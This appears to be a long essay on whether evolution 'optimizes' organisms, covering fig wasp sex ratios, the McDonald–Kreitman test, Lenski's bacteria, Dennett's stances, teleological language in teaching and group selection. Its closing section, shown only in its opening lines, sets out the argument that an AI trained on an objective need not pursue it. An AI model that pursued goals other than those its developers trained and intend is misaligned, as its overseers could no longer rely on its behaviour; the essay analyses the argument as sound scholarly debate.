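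In *Historical constraints and heterospecific interference lead to maladaptive sex ratio changes*, Greeff, Mnguni and Warren (2025) found a case in which the simple rule gives the wrong answer. If the second female belongs to another species, the first female's sons still compete only with each other for mates, so she should keep the proportion of sons that suits a lone mother. In the experiment, females that shared a fig with another species had fewer daughters, which left them with too high a proportion of sons. The loss of daughters was clear, though the sample was only 20 clutches. In nature, about 30% of the figs that contained this wasp also contained another species.

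There is some evidence that mothers behave more subtly. In *Optimal sex allocation in a fig wasp*, Greeff and Newman (2010) found that a model in which mothers take account of both their own and the other female's number of eggs fitted the data 36 times better than one in which they consider only their own. Even so, large clutches contained too few sons, and the deviations typically reduced fitness by about 1%. Fig wasp populations are large enough for selection to act on a 1% reduction, so drift is an unlikely explanation.

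The claim that selection favoured daughters in fig wasps is very well supported. In a population where half of all offspring are male, a lone mother with 10% sons has 80% more reproductive success than one with 50%. The claim that selection optimized how fig wasps adjust their sex ratio to the number of mothers is much more doubtful, because these adjustments bring smaller gains and a crude rule explains a good deal of what the wasps do.

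### The McDonald–Kreitman test

For most traits, we can't calculate the best value the way Hamilton did. We can instead look for traces of selection in DNA with the McDonald–Kreitman test, which compares mutations that change the protein a gene encodes (replacement mutations) with those that don't (synonymous mutations).

In 1991, John McDonald and Martin Kreitman compared copies of *Adh*, the gene for an enzyme that breaks down alcohol, from three species of fruit fly. They counted the fixed differences between species and the variants, or polymorphisms, within species.

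| | Replacement | Synonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed differences between species | 7 | 17 |
| Polymorphisms within species | 2 | 42 |

If all these mutations were neutral, the ratio of replacement to synonymous mutations should be about the same in both rows, because neutral fixed differences start out as neutral polymorphisms. Strongly harmful mutations hardly affect either row, since selection removes them quickly. A helpful mutation spreads so fast that we seldom observe it as a polymorphism, but it adds a fixed difference.

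Within species, there are 2/42, or 0.048, replacement polymorphisms for every synonymous one. So 17 synonymous differences between species should come with about 0.8 replacement differences, but there were seven. The estimated share of replacement differences that selection drove to fixation is

α = 1 − (17 × 2)/(7 × 42) = 0.88

The estimate of 88% is very uncertain because it depends on only two replacement polymorphisms. A standard calculation gives a 95% range of about 39% to 98%. The test also doesn't identify which of the seven differences were helpful, or what they helped with. We can't conclude from α that "evolution optimized the enzyme for breaking down the alcohol in rotting fruit" without also studying what the enzymes do.

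Biologists have since applied the test to thousands of genes at once. Estimates of α are often around half for fruit flies and usually between zero and 20% for humans. Our ancestors' smaller effective population, which made drift stronger, probably explains part of the difference.

Slightly harmful mutations can bias these estimates in either direction. Suppose a survey finds 100 fixed differences of each kind, 50 replacement polymorphisms and 100 synonymous ones. The test gives an α of 50%. But if 20 of the 50 replacement polymorphisms are slightly harmful and will never become fixed, only 30 are neutral, and the true figure is 70%.

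The test can make the opposite error, overestimating adaptation, if the population used to be smaller. Drift may then have fixed slightly harmful mutations that selection now keeps out. Suppose 20 of the 100 replacement differences arose this way and the survey finds only 30 replacement polymorphisms, all neutral. The test gives an adaptive share of 70%, but the true share is 50%. Chen and colleagues warned about distortions of this kind in evidence for adaptation. Researchers can reduce the first bias by leaving out rare variants, which are more likely to be harmful. The second is harder to correct because they need to know the population's past size.

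### Lenski's bacteria

In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single ancestral strain. They live in flasks with a small amount of glucose, which runs out every day. Researchers then move 1% of each population to a fresh flask, where it grows a hundredfold over about 6.6 generations. Jeffrey Barrick's laboratory in Texas took over the experiment in 2022, and the populations have now passed 80,000 generations.

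The researchers freeze samples every 500 generations and can revive them, so they can compete evolved bacteria directly against their ancestor, which nobody can do with finches or humans. If the evolved bacteria did no better, the claim that selection had improved their growth in these flasks would be false.

They do much better. In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski reported that after 50,000 generations, the evolved bacteria grew about 70% faster than the ancestor in direct competition. Fitness rose quickly at first and then more slowly, but it didn't level off. A curve with a ceiling fitted the data less well than a power law, which keeps rising forever at a decreasing rate. With roughly the values they estimated, fitness after *t* generations is

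*w* = (1 + 0.005*t*)^0.095

The ancestor has a fitness of 1. The power law gives 1.45 after 10,000 generations, 1.69 after 50,000 and 1.72 after 60,000, so the first 10,000 generations added 0.45 and the last 10,000 added only 0.03. Later measurements, up to 60,000 generations, agreed with the power law, but they can't rule out a ceiling that the bacteria are still far from reaching.

Alejandro Couce and colleagues (2024) showed why progress slows down. They disrupted genes in the ancestor and in bacteria from later generations, then measured the effects on growth. The share of harmful mutations had changed little, but mutations that greatly improved growth had become much rarer. Which mutations were beneficial had also changed, so the set of possible improvements was not fixed.

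Many changes occurred in more than one population. All twelve populations grow faster on glucose and have larger cells. Olivier Tenaillon and colleagues reported in 2016 that, in populations with normal mutation rates, about half of the mutations that changed a protein fell in about 2% of the genes. This repetition is good evidence of selection, because drift would have scattered the mutations more widely.

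But repetition alone doesn't show that selection was the only cause. All twelve populations lost the ability to feed on ribose, a sugar that their flasks don't contain. Researchers found that losing the relevant genes increases fitness by 1 to 2%, but also that mutations removing these genes occur unusually often. Selection and mutation bias together explain why all twelve populations lost the ability.

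Only one population evolved the ability to feed on citrate, which the flasks have always contained but *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. The ability appeared after about 31,500 generations. Zachary Blount and colleagues thawed earlier samples from that population and let them evolve again. The ability reappeared only in bacteria from about generation 20,000 or later, which suggests that earlier mutations had made it more likely to evolve.

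In 2016 another group evolved bacteria that use citrate within weeks, under conditions that selected for it more strongly. So the change is not inherently as rare as the original experiment suggested. But all twelve of the original populations had citrate available, and the one that evolved the ability to use it gained a great advantage. The other eleven have gone without it for tens of thousands of generations, so a trait's usefulness doesn't show that selection will produce it.

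"Selection made these bacteria better at growing in their flasks" is about as well supported as any claim about natural selection. "Optimized" is less accurate if it means the bacteria have reached the best possible state, since they are still improving. In most of the populations, different lineages have also coexisted for thousands of generations, probably because each does better when it is rare. A single fitness score can't fully describe such a population.

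### Orzack and Sober's test of adaptationism

None of these results tells us whether empirical adaptationism is true, meaning the general claim that selection is nearly all-powerful. Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality models and the test of adaptationism*, proposed testing it by combining studies of many traits. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they distinguish three claims about a trait, each stronger than the one before:

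- Natural selection played some role in its evolution.
- Selection was an important cause.
- Selection is a sufficient explanation, and the trait is the best of the available alternatives.

In their view, adaptationism says that the third claim is true of most traits above the molecular level. To test the claim for a given trait, we compare a "censored" model, which includes only selection, with an "uncensored" model, which adds other factors such as drift or genetic constraints. Selection is sufficient if these factors don't significantly improve the predictions.

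The censored model has to predict the right numbers, and it has to do so for each individual. If the model predicts 25% sons, but half the mothers in a population have 10% sons and the other half have 40%, the average is right but no mother is behaving optimally. Orzack and Sober found only four published analyses that checked both requirements.

Hamilton's formula would probably fail this test for fig wasps at present. The 2022 review reports that the sex ratios of mothers' broods usually vary more than chance would explain, and a model that includes the habit of laying sons first may well predict them better. The second claim would still hold, since selection is clearly an important cause of the bias towards daughters.

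Godfrey-Smith points out that the uncensored model is usually more complex, and that a complex model can fit existing data better just by matching chance patterns in them. Researchers can correct for this by using a score that penalizes each additional parameter, as Greeff and colleagues did when they compared models of wasp clutches, or by testing both models on new data.

In 1996, Robert Brandon and Mark Rausher raised a deeper objection. They argued that whether a trait is locally optimal is a separate question from how important selection was, so optimality models are the wrong tool for measuring selection's importance. The sickle-cell allele illustrates this, because selection alone holds it at a frequency where most people don't have the best genotype. An optimality model that predicted the best genotype for everyone would fail, but not because selection was weak. Orzack and Sober could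 fairly reply that inheritance is constraining selection here, and that adaptationists deny that such constraints matter much. But then their test measures how often organisms reach an optimum rather than how much selection contributes.

Mingjun Zhang argued in 2022 that we can't always separate the contributions of selection and drift. One of his cases is Wright's shifting balance, where drift takes a group across a valley of low fitness and selection then takes it up a higher peak. In another, drift eliminates a new mutation that would have been fitter. Suppose two helpful mutations arise, and the better one disappears by chance while it is still rare. Selection then spreads the other, which becomes the fittest variant in the population. An optimality model that compares only the surviving variants correctly predicts this outcome, but the result would have been different without drift.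 In such cases we can't attribute a percentage of the outcome to selection, just as we can't attribute a percentage of a rectangle's area to its width.

Novick draws on Zhang's cases to argue that Orzack and Sober's test covers outcomes but not how populations reached them. The same optimality model fits a species that crossed a fitness valley by drift and one that had the best variant from the start. We can conclude that selection explains why the best variant replaced the others in each species, but not that it explains everything about how that variant evolved.

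Combining the studies would also require a fair sample of traits. A sample of only sex ratios would favour adaptationism, because biologists study sex ratios partly for their unusually direct connection with fitness. The result would depend on which alternative forms we compare, too. Jon Wilkins and Godfrey-Smith suggested in 2009 that adaptationism may be appropriate when we compare similar forms, but not when we compare every form that organisms might conceivably have taken. Selection may be enough to explain why a fig wasp has 20% sons instead of 30%, but to explain why no wasp is as big as a horse, we would also need to know how insects breathe and grow.

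## Deciding when as-if talk of design is worth using

Biologists predicted the sex ratios of fig wasps by asking what a mother should do to have the most grandchildren, although wasps don't reason this way. Daniel Dennett gave the best-known explanation of why treating organisms as if they reasoned can produce successful predictions. His critics think biologists now rely too much on this approach.

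### One chess computer, three stances

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) describes three "stances" you could take to predict a chess computer's next move.

| Stance | What you assume | How you predict the move | When you go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | The computer obeys the laws of physics | Trace the electricity through the circuits | You have the physics or the wiring wrong |
| Design | Every part does its job | Follow the program step by step | A part breaks |
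| Intentional | The computer wants to win, knows the position and chooses well | Work out the best move | A part breaks, or the program plays badly |

The physical stance is useful if someone has spilled water into the computer, but tracing every circuit through a game would take far too long. The design stance is quicker, though Dennett thought that by 1971 the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way. That leaves the intentional stance, which is less precise. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) estimates that it usually rules out only 90% of the legal moves, which would leave three in a position with 30.

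Dennett doesn't think we need to ask whether a chess-playing computer really wants to win. We would predict the same move whether we called its goal a desire or a line in a program. He expects the intentional stance to work when we have reason to think something is well designed and that the physical and design stances are impractical.

Dennett argues that natural selection gives us reason to expect living things to be well designed. If we found strange creatures on another planet and knew that they had evolved by selection, we could find out what threatens and sustains them, work out what they ought to want, and predict what they would do. But Dennett was too confident in 1971 when he wrote that evolution must do its job in the long run. Drift, genetic constraints or a recent change in the environment can leave a population well short of the best design, so we would have to check for these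 on the new planet too.

### Reasons that nobody had

Ants carry their dead out of the nest, which keeps it clean. But the blog post *Nature's Mind* (2005) explains that they are only reacting to a chemical and have no idea of death or hygiene. The post quotes Dennett on who recognized that this was a good idea: "Who else but Mother Nature herself? That is to say: nobody."

Dennett calls such a reason a *free-floating rationale*. It explains why a trait exists, but nobody had it in mind. Another of his examples is the newly hatched cuckoo, which rolls the other eggs out of the nest. The reason is that the other chicks would compete with it for food. The cuckoo doesn't know this, and neither does selection. The causal explanation is that cuckoos that got rid of the other eggs were better fed and left more descendants.

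So Dennett's Mother Nature is a designer with no foresight and no thoughts. He says that she "chose" hearts for pumping and not for their rhythm, which is Sober's distinction between selection for and selection of. He suggests that her choices look clever partly because we see only the successes, while plenty of stupid designs may have arisen and died out.

In a 1987 essay, Dennett also argued that our own goals are no more original than Mother Nature's. An original goal is one that doesn't derive from anyone else's. A drinks machine that accepts American quarters has no original goals, because it counts as a quarter detector only in virtue of people having made it to detect quarters. Dennett imagines moving the machine to Panama, where a local coin has the same size and weight. If a drinks company chooses the machine because it accepts the local coin, the machine becomes a detector of that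 coin, though nothing inside it has changed.

Suppose you want to see the 25th century and arrange to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. You build a robot to carry and protect the capsule. Because you will be asleep, the robot has to make its own plans, find energy and form alliances with other robots. Many philosophers would say that its goals still derive from yours. But Dawkins describes organisms as survival machines for their genes, and Dennett points out that this puts us in the robot's position. If the robot's goals are derived because you built it, then ours are too, because natural selection built us. Nanay (2006) finds this strategy surprising, since Dennett puts people and computers on the same footing by arguing that human goals are derived too, rather than by denying that computers' goals are derived.

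The argument works well against anyone who thinks a goal is real only if it has no further source. It doesn't show that selection has goals in the way you do when you build the robot. You have a goal before you start and could tell someone about it, but we can only infer selection's goals from what survived. Dennett accepts this, and says that if two interpretations of a trait are equally well supported, there is no fact about which is right.

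Derived goals also need not match the goals they came from. Dennett says the robot might spend a century on projects that would horrify you, and that people can ignore the interests of their genes. So even if he is right about where our goals come from, we would still have to study people to find out what those goals are.

### Why Dennett thinks the patterns are real

A stance that predicts well could still be a fiction. Dennett thinks it is more than that, and he explains why with a picture of 900 dots that form five black bars on a white background, with random errors added. We could send someone an exact copy by listing the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits, or by describing the bars and listing the exceptions. If 1% of the dots are wrong, an efficient code needs only about 73 bits for the exceptions. If 25% are wrong, the exceptions take about 730 bits. At 50% they take all 900,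 so describing the bars no longer saves anything.

For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description. Suppose half of 100 cactus populations have spines, and we already know where the plant-eating animals live. If we use "cacti grow spines to keep herbivores off" to predict which populations have spines and are right about 90 of them, we can record which ones have spines in about 47 bits instead of 100. By Dennett's standard, the sentence therefore describes a real pattern.

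But "cacti tend to have spines where herbivores live" would save just as many bits without mentioning what the cactus is trying to do. We can also briefly describe how a ball moves in a bowl. So Dennett's criterion shows that there is a regularity, but we need a further argument to show that goals are the best way to describe it.

Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is only a mathematical point, but physicists take it seriously because it helps them describe real forces. The centre of the smallest sphere containing all the socks Dennett has ever lost is just as well defined, but useless. He calls his position "mild realism".

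Dennett's view is closest to the as-if reading. But he thinks that talk of human goals works the same way, so he wouldn't accept that the literal reading adds a deeper kind of goal. His interpreters disagree about how realist his view is. Stich notes in *Connectionism, Realism, and realism* that Dennett used to call his view "instrumentalism", the idea that a theory is only a tool for prediction, but later called this word choice a tactical error. Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how realist *Real Patterns* is and proposes a stricter criterion, which requires that a short program can work out how the pattern applies to the physical system.

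Ruth Millikan has a more basic disagreement with Dennett. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, she says he treats the intentional stance as more fundamental than the design stance, which always leaves us some freedom in deciding what nature's purposes are, and what our own are. On her account, a trait's history determines its function whatever stance we take.

Von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, agrees with Dennett that we would miss real patterns in selection if we took only the physical stance, but thinks the intentional stance is more elaborate than we need. This seems right. To predict a chess computer's moves, we have to attribute beliefs to it as well as goals, since it may walk into a trap it hasn't detected. We don't need to attribute beliefs to natural selection, since we never predict that it will favour the wrong beak through misjudging the seeds.

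### Darwinian paranoia

Godfrey-Smith thinks people who look for reasons in evolution find it hard to stop. He borrows the phrase "Darwinian paranoia" from Richard Francis for the habit of seeing reasons, plots and strategies behind everything that evolves. Like Gould and Lewontin, he expects a biologist to look for another story when the first one fails.

People see agents easily. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed adults a short film of two triangles and a circle moving in and out of a box, and the viewers described what the shapes were trying to do. So we should be wary when a story about an organism's strategy merely feels like a good explanation. Wilson reports that Okasha thinks agential thinking partly reflects facts about organisms and partly our tendency to project human psychology onto them.

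Dennett replied in 2011 that he had expected Godfrey-Smith to offer "a parade of Bad Examples" of biologists whom agential thinking had led astray, but found none. His complaint is fair, since a way of thinking can be addictive and still be good. The biologist Andy Gardner likewise argued in 2019 that scientific concepts are justified by their usefulness. But Okasha pointed out in response that a concept isn't necessarily useful just because biologists often use it.

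In *Agential thinking*, Veit (2021) tries to provide the missing examples. He thinks talk of agents has two main dangers. It can stop biologists from thinking of other hypotheses, particularly if they assign the wrong goal. It can also bring back essentialism, which here means treating evolution as the story of some special thing that persists through the changes. An agent has to last long enough to achieve its goals, so people who think in terms of agents tend to look for something that lasts, such as a gene that survives as copies. But a population of finches can evolve deeper beaks even if no bird is a copy of any other.

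This second danger seems less serious, because a biologist can avoid it by treating the finch, not its genes, as the agent, without having to suppose that the finch lives forever. The first is more worrying because it is hard to notice a hypothesis that nobody has thought of.

Much of this talk relies on a comparison between organisms and artefacts. In 2002, Tim Lewens agreed with critics of adaptationism that reverse engineering, or working out what something is for from how it is built, can easily mislead biologists. But he argued that it can also mislead people who study artefacts. Someone who found an old typewriter, for example, might wrongly assume that its keys were arranged for the fastest possible typing. The failures of reverse engineering therefore don't by themselves show that organisms are unlike artefacts.

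Selection differs from an engineer in important ways, though, as Lewens stressed in a later paper on biologists who treat selection as a designer. An engineer can start with a problem, borrow a part from another machine, or abandon a design and begin again. Selection has no list of problems to solve, and while an engineer's intermediate designs can be useless, an animal whose legs are halfway to a better design still has to run. Asking what a good engineer would have done may therefore give an answer that selection could never have reached.

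### A test for as-if talk

Talk of agents sometimes helps, as Dennett argues, and sometimes hinders, as Veit argues, so we should judge each use separately. As-if talk is worth using if it leads to a prediction that the plain causal account hadn't already suggested, and if whoever uses it states the conditions under which the prediction should hold. The plain causal account is what we already know about how a trait develops, what it does, and how it has affected reproduction.

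The first requirement rules out cases where as-if talk only summarizes what biologists already know. Veit suspects that many of its apparent successes are like this. The second requirement makes it harder to rescue a failed prediction by inventing a new goal.

Darwin's work on the Madagascan orchid *Angraecum sesquipedale* passes the test. In 1862 he examined flowers with a nectar tube more than 11 inches long and nectar only at the bottom. He asked what use such a tube could be, and predicted that Madagascar had moths with tongues 10 to 11 inches long. No one had described such a moth there. In 1903 Walter Rothschild and Karl Jordan described one with a tongue of about the right length, and biologists later observed it feeding from the orchid.

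A description of how the tube grows wouldn't have led anyone to look for a moth. Darwin also had a causal story about why long tubes would spread, in which a moth that has to push its head into the flower picks up more pollen. His prediction therefore depended on the orchid needing an insect to carry its pollen, the insect visiting for the nectar, and the insect not having died out. If the orchid had turned out to fertilize itself, he would have had no reason to predict the moth.

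The prediction's success doesn't show how the tube and the tongue evolved. Lutz Wasserthal suggested in 1997 that long tongues first helped moths keep away from predators lurking on flowers, and that the orchids adapted to the moths afterwards. Both histories predict a long-tongued moth.

Veit's best example of failure is the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. Its cells normally float separately in broth, but some mutants make a glue that holds them together in a mat at the surface, where there is more oxygen. Other mutants, which biologists call cheats, then stop making the glue. They still get the oxygen but use no resources making glue, so they multiply until the mat falls apart.

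In 2010 Paul Rainey and Benjamin Kerr suggested that the mat might do better with cheats than without them, since cheats can leave the mat and might start new ones, acting much like seeds. Katrin Hammerschmidt and colleagues tested this in 2014 and found that groups did better with a life cycle that included the cheats than with one that eliminated them. We would expect the opposite if we thought of the mat as a cooperative group with cheats in it.

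The as-if prediction was wrong, and it was made without stating the conditions under which it should hold. Cells that stop making glue, the "cheats", harm the mat they live in, but over several generations of mats they can be how mats reproduce. To make a clear prediction from "cheats harm the group", we have to specify the period over which we measure the group's success and whether new groups count towards it.

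This doesn't count against all as-if talk. When Rainey and Kerr suggest that the cheats might work like seeds, they too are asking what the cells could be good for. Veit admits that the mistake may have been calling these cells cheats rather than thinking about agents. The biologist Corina Tarnita recommends "producers" and "non-producers" instead, which would leave both possibilities open. She gives a similar example from another bacterium, *Myxococcus xanthus*. One strain could survive starvation only by exploiting others, but in the laboratory it evolved into a strain that could survive on its own and dominated its rivals.

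An example that Dennett admires is harder to judge. Many animals, from fish to humans, have nerve circuits that respond strongly to patterns with left–right symmetry. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg suggested that this is because, before people built churches and bridges, almost the only thing that looked like this was another animal facing you. If so, the circuits roughly detect that somebody is looking at the animal, and we should expect a fish to turn towards such a pattern or get ready to flee. Dennett says that this is the normal response. But it supports as-if talk only if Braitenberg's idea led someone to look for the response, not if biologists already knew about it and were explaining it afterwards.

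### Why an as-if claim is not like a frictionless plane

Gardner defends talk of agents as a kind of modelling, and all models leave something out. Physics students, for example, calculate how a block slides down a slope while ignoring friction. We might think "the cactus wants to keep herbivores off" is the same kind of simplification.

The difference is in how we correct them. A block on a slope at angle θ accelerates at

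*a* = *g*(sin θ − μ cos θ)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 m/s²) and μ measures friction. On a 30-degree slope without friction, the block accelerates at 4.90 m/s². If μ is 0.05, the true figure is 4.48, and if μ is 0.01, it is 4.82. The smaller the friction, the better the idealized answer, and we can always put the friction back in.

We can't do this with the cactus's desire, because there is no series of cacti that come closer and closer to really wanting to avoid being eaten. To improve on the sentence, we have to replace it with an account of how spines affected the reproduction of the plant's ancestors. The philosopher Peter Smith made a related point against Dennett's comparison of beliefs and desires to centres of gravity. Treating the earth and the moon as two points is a first approximation to a more accurate calculation, but Dennett doesn't think that talk of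 beliefs and desires merely approximates a truth we could state better without it.

As-if explanations often include ordinary idealizations too. A biologist who says that a bird is "trying" to raise as many chicks as possible may also assume that every egg takes the same amount of resources to produce. The biologist can correct that assumption by measuring the actual amounts.

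## What purposive wording does to understanding

Biologists can usually replace a sentence about what a cactus wants with a causal account, but someone still learning about natural selection may take the sentence literally. Psychologists and teachers have studied learners much more than they have studied biologists.

### Judging explanations in a hurry

In 2009 the psychologists Deborah Kelemen and Evelyn Rosset asked undergraduates to judge whether one-sentence explanations of why things happen were good or bad. Some students had unlimited time, others had to answer fairly quickly, and a third group had only about three seconds per sentence. Students under time pressure accepted significantly more false explanations that appealed to a purpose, but they made no more mistakes on the control sentences, so the effect was not just carelessness.

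Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013), in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, gave a similar test to physical scientists, who normally reject purposes as explanations of natural events. Of its 100 sentences, 30 gave a false purpose for something in nature, such as "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe." The scientists also accepted more of these sentences when they had to answer quickly. They did no better than humanities scholars, which suggests that a long education weakens the habit but training in physical science doesn't weaken it further.

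Julia Gouvea and Matthew Simon objected in 2018 that people might agree with a sentence like "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe" without believing that it explains anything. Trees do produce oxygen, and animals do need it. This objection is more serious when people have three seconds to answer, because they can easily miss the words "so that".

Even if we set this objection aside, the scientists weren't evolutionary biologists, and nobody asked them to draw conclusions from a phrase like "selection favours". The experiments are good evidence that purposes come to mind easily, even for people who reject them on reflection, but they don't show whether biologists with time to think are misled by their own shorthand.

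### Teaching children with different stories

Legare, Lane and Evans (2013), in *Anthropomorphizing Science*, tested the effect of wording more directly. They told 88 children aged 5 to 12 about animals that had changed over time, using three kinds of story. One described what the animals wanted, another what they needed to survive, and the third gave an accurate account of natural selection. The stories about wants were the least likely to lead children to a correct interpretation. The stories about needs did about as well as the accurate ones.

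The result for needs is surprising, because "the finches needed bigger beaks" doesn't explain how they got them. Legare and colleagues suggest that thinking about needs may give children a first step towards the real explanation. With only 88 children of such different ages, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between the two kinds of story. It also tested the animals' own wants, so it is weak evidence about sentences in which Mother Nature wants something.

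Kelemen and colleagues (2014), in *Young Children Can Be Taught Basic Natural Selection*, consider it a mistake to think that an animal's efforts, or a personified force called "Evolution", can transform individuals to give them the traits they need. They don't object to children mentioning what a trait is useful for. They read children aged 5 to 8 a picture book that explained step by step how a population changed. The children could apply the explanation to other animals, and still understood it three months later.

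Kampourakis (2020), in *Students' "teleological misconceptions" in evolution education*, makes a similar distinction. He points out that explanations by natural selection do explain a trait by what it does, so a student who says that we have hearts because they pump blood may be right. He blames students' mistakes on what he calls the design stance, meaning an intuitive impression that nature is designed. (Dennett uses the same phrase for a method of prediction.)

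Young children may also be less inclined to explain things by purpose than psychologists expected. *Following Darwin's footsteps* (2021) reports surprisingly few purposive answers from elementary school pupils. A classroom activity improved their overall understanding of natural selection but didn't significantly improve their use of the idea that some variants reproduce more than others. This gap is serious because pupils need that idea to explain evolution without purposes.

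### Teaching university students

In 2017 Elizabeth Barnes and colleagues published a study of undergraduates taking a one-semester course on evolutionary medicine. At the start, 190 students answered 20 questions about natural selection and rated their agreement with three purposive claims, such as the claim that evolutionary changes arise in response to an organism's needs. Among students who took the tests again at the end, the average score rose from 14.1 to 16.4. Average agreement with the purposive claims fell from 3.8 to 2.4 on a five-point scale.

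Students who still agreed with the claims at the end had learned less, even after the researchers accounted for initial scores, religiosity and other factors. Whether students accepted evolution at the start made no clear difference to how much they learned.

Barnes and colleagues concluded that purposive thinking interferes with learning, but the causation could run the other way. They used students' agreement with three purposive claims at the end of the course to predict what the students had learned by then, and students who have understood natural selection will stop agreeing that it responds to needs. Two of the claims also included, roughly, the idea that selection promotes health. That idea is a mistake about what selection increases, so the test of purposive thinking was partly a test of biology.

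In a study published in 2022, a professor at the University of North Carolina at Asheville tried to reduce purposive thinking directly. Students in a course on evolution and health learned to recognize purposive statements and corrected them in quizzes. Among the 48 students with complete surveys, average agreement with false statements about purpose fell from 3.0 to 2.0 on a five-point scale, and the average score on 14 questions about natural selection rose from 9.0 to 10.3.

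Neither changed significantly among 26 students in the same professor's physiology course. But that course didn't set out to teach evolution, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the exercises rather than from ordinary lessons about evolution. Unlike Barnes and colleagues, the researchers found that agreement with purposive statements at the end of the course didn't predict understanding once they controlled for initial scores and other factors.

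Some of the students' comments suggest that removing purposes can cause a different misunderstanding. One said the hardest part was grasping that evolution is random, and another wrote that "we evolved this way by chance". Mutations may be random with respect to what is useful, but selection isn't, as the finches in the drought show. A purposive sentence at least conveys that some variants do better for a reason, so a teacher who crosses it out should replace it with the causal explanation.

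The class also discussed a textbook sentence saying that adaptations "evolve to promote health" only insofar as health helps an individual have more surviving offspring. Some students thought at first that this was a mistake, but the class concluded that it was legitimate shorthand because the rest of the paragraph explained the mechanism. This example is closer to how biologists use purposive language than anything in the timed experiments, but it is only an anecdote.

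More recent work also supports explaining the mistake over banning the words. *Explaining "Why" Matters* (Elgamal, Brown and Kelemen, 2026) reports that people learn counterintuitive material better if the teaching includes a mechanistic explanation of misconceptions. Personification may have other benefits. *The Earth is alive* (Pizza and Kelemen, 2025) found that attributing agency to the Earth makes people more concerned about the environment, but this is an effect on their values and doesn't show that they understand the Earth any better.

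### Breeding for the good of the group

Purposive thinking has been blamed for mistakes in research as well as in classrooms. In 1962 the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued that many animals limit their own breeding so that the group doesn't run out of food. He reasoned that groups without this restraint would starve and restrained groups would replace them.

The difficulty is that fast breeders spread within each group. Suppose slow breeders leave two surviving offspring each, while fast breeders leave three. If slow breeders start as 90% of the group, they will make up less than 14% after ten generations. Slow breeding can last only if groups full of fast breeders keep dying out and slow breeders replace them. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* explains that this works best when groups are small, their members are closely related,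 few animals move between groups, and no survivors of a failed group breed elsewhere. Most biologists think these conditions are rare.

A laboratory can create them, though. The biologist Michael Wade selected whole populations of flour beetles (*Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, 1976). Every 37 days he counted the adults in each population. In one treatment he used the largest populations to found the next generation of populations, and in another he used the smallest. A third treatment, for comparison, had no selection between groups.

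The treatments diverged within three or four generations. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* reports that after nine rounds, the populations selected for large size averaged 178 beetles and those selected for small size averaged 20. Without selection between groups, the average fell from over 200 to about 50, which Wade attributes to selection among individuals.

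Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, used this experiment in his 2007 essay *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*. He argued that biologists had expected restraint because they imagined how they would solve overpopulation themselves. But when Wade selected for small populations, Yudkowsky wrote, the adult beetles evolved to eat eggs and larvae, especially female larvae, rather than to have fewer young.

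Wade's summary of his results supports only part of this account. It lists cannibalism among the causes of the differences in population size, along with changes in development time, body weight and fecundity (the number of eggs the beetles lay), so lower birth rates may well have contributed too. The summary doesn't mention female larvae. Adult flour beetles already eat eggs, as *Priority determines Tribolium competitive outcome in a food-limited environment* notes, so selection could have increased an existing habit.

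Yudkowsky's version also leaves out the populations selected for large size. If cannibalism helps explain why the two treatments differed, beetles in these populations must have eaten fewer of one another's young than those in the populations selected for small size. Selection between groups could therefore produce gentler behaviour when that increased the numbers Wade was counting.

The experiment also did not directly test Wynne-Edwards's theory. He thought that restrained groups would survive because they saved food, whereas Wade chose populations for having few adults, whatever the cause. Lecture slides from the University of Utah even cite the flour beetles as evidence *for* group selection, because group selection was more powerful in these experiments than mathematical models had predicted.

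Yudkowsky is still right about the danger of asking what a sensible person would do. If you wanted fewer beetles, you would probably think of smaller families before you thought of eating the children, but both reduce the number of adults. But the experiment can't show why biologists believed in restraint. Wynne-Edwards had a causal theory about groups dying out, and he could have been wrong about how often that happens without imagining nature as a person.

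### Three sentences reworded

One way to find out what a purposive sentence contributes is to write the causal sentence that could replace it.

| Purposive sentence | Causal replacement | Length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Giraffes evolved long necks to reach high leaves. | Among the ancestors of giraffes, those with longer necks reached more leaves and left more offspring, who inherited long necks. | 8 → 20 |
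| A fig wasp mother tries to have as many grandchildren as possible. | Fig wasps inherited their way of dividing eggs between sons and daughters from mothers who had more grandchildren than their rivals. | 12 → 21 |
| Animals breed slowly for the good of the group. | Groups of slow breeders outlasted groups of fast breeders often enough to make up for the fast breeders' advantage within each group. | 9 → 22 |

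Rewriting the giraffe sentence without purposive wording loses only brevity. The longer version makes it easier to see what we would have to check, including whether long necks spread because they helped giraffes reach leaves. Some biologists think the necks spread partly because male giraffes fight with them.

Rewording the wasp sentence in causal terms loses something more useful, a way to make predictions. If we assume a mother is trying to have as many grandchildren as possible, we can calculate how many sons she should have when three females share a fig. The causal sentence only describes her ancestors, so to get the same prediction from it, we have to add that the wasps still live in similar conditions and that selection had time to produce the best ratio of sons to daughters.

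The sentence about slow breeding loses most of its plausibility when "for the good of the group", which sounds like a reason, is replaced with a claim about how quickly groups die out. Someone would have to measure that rate. In the example with two and three offspring, slow breeders fall from 90% of the group to less than half in six generations, so groups of fast breeders would have to die out very often for slow breeding to persist.

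## Judging the argument from evolution to AI training

Writers on AI risk use "evolution optimized humans for inclusive genetic fitness" as the first premise of an argument about AI training:

1. Evolution optimized humans for inclusive genetic fitness.
2. Humans don't pursue inclusive genetic fitness. For example, they use contraception.
3. So if developers train an AI on some objective, the AI need not pursue that objective.

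The conclusion is only that the AI need not pursue the objective, but many people who use the argument want to show that it probably or almost certainly won't.

### From a possibility to a prediction

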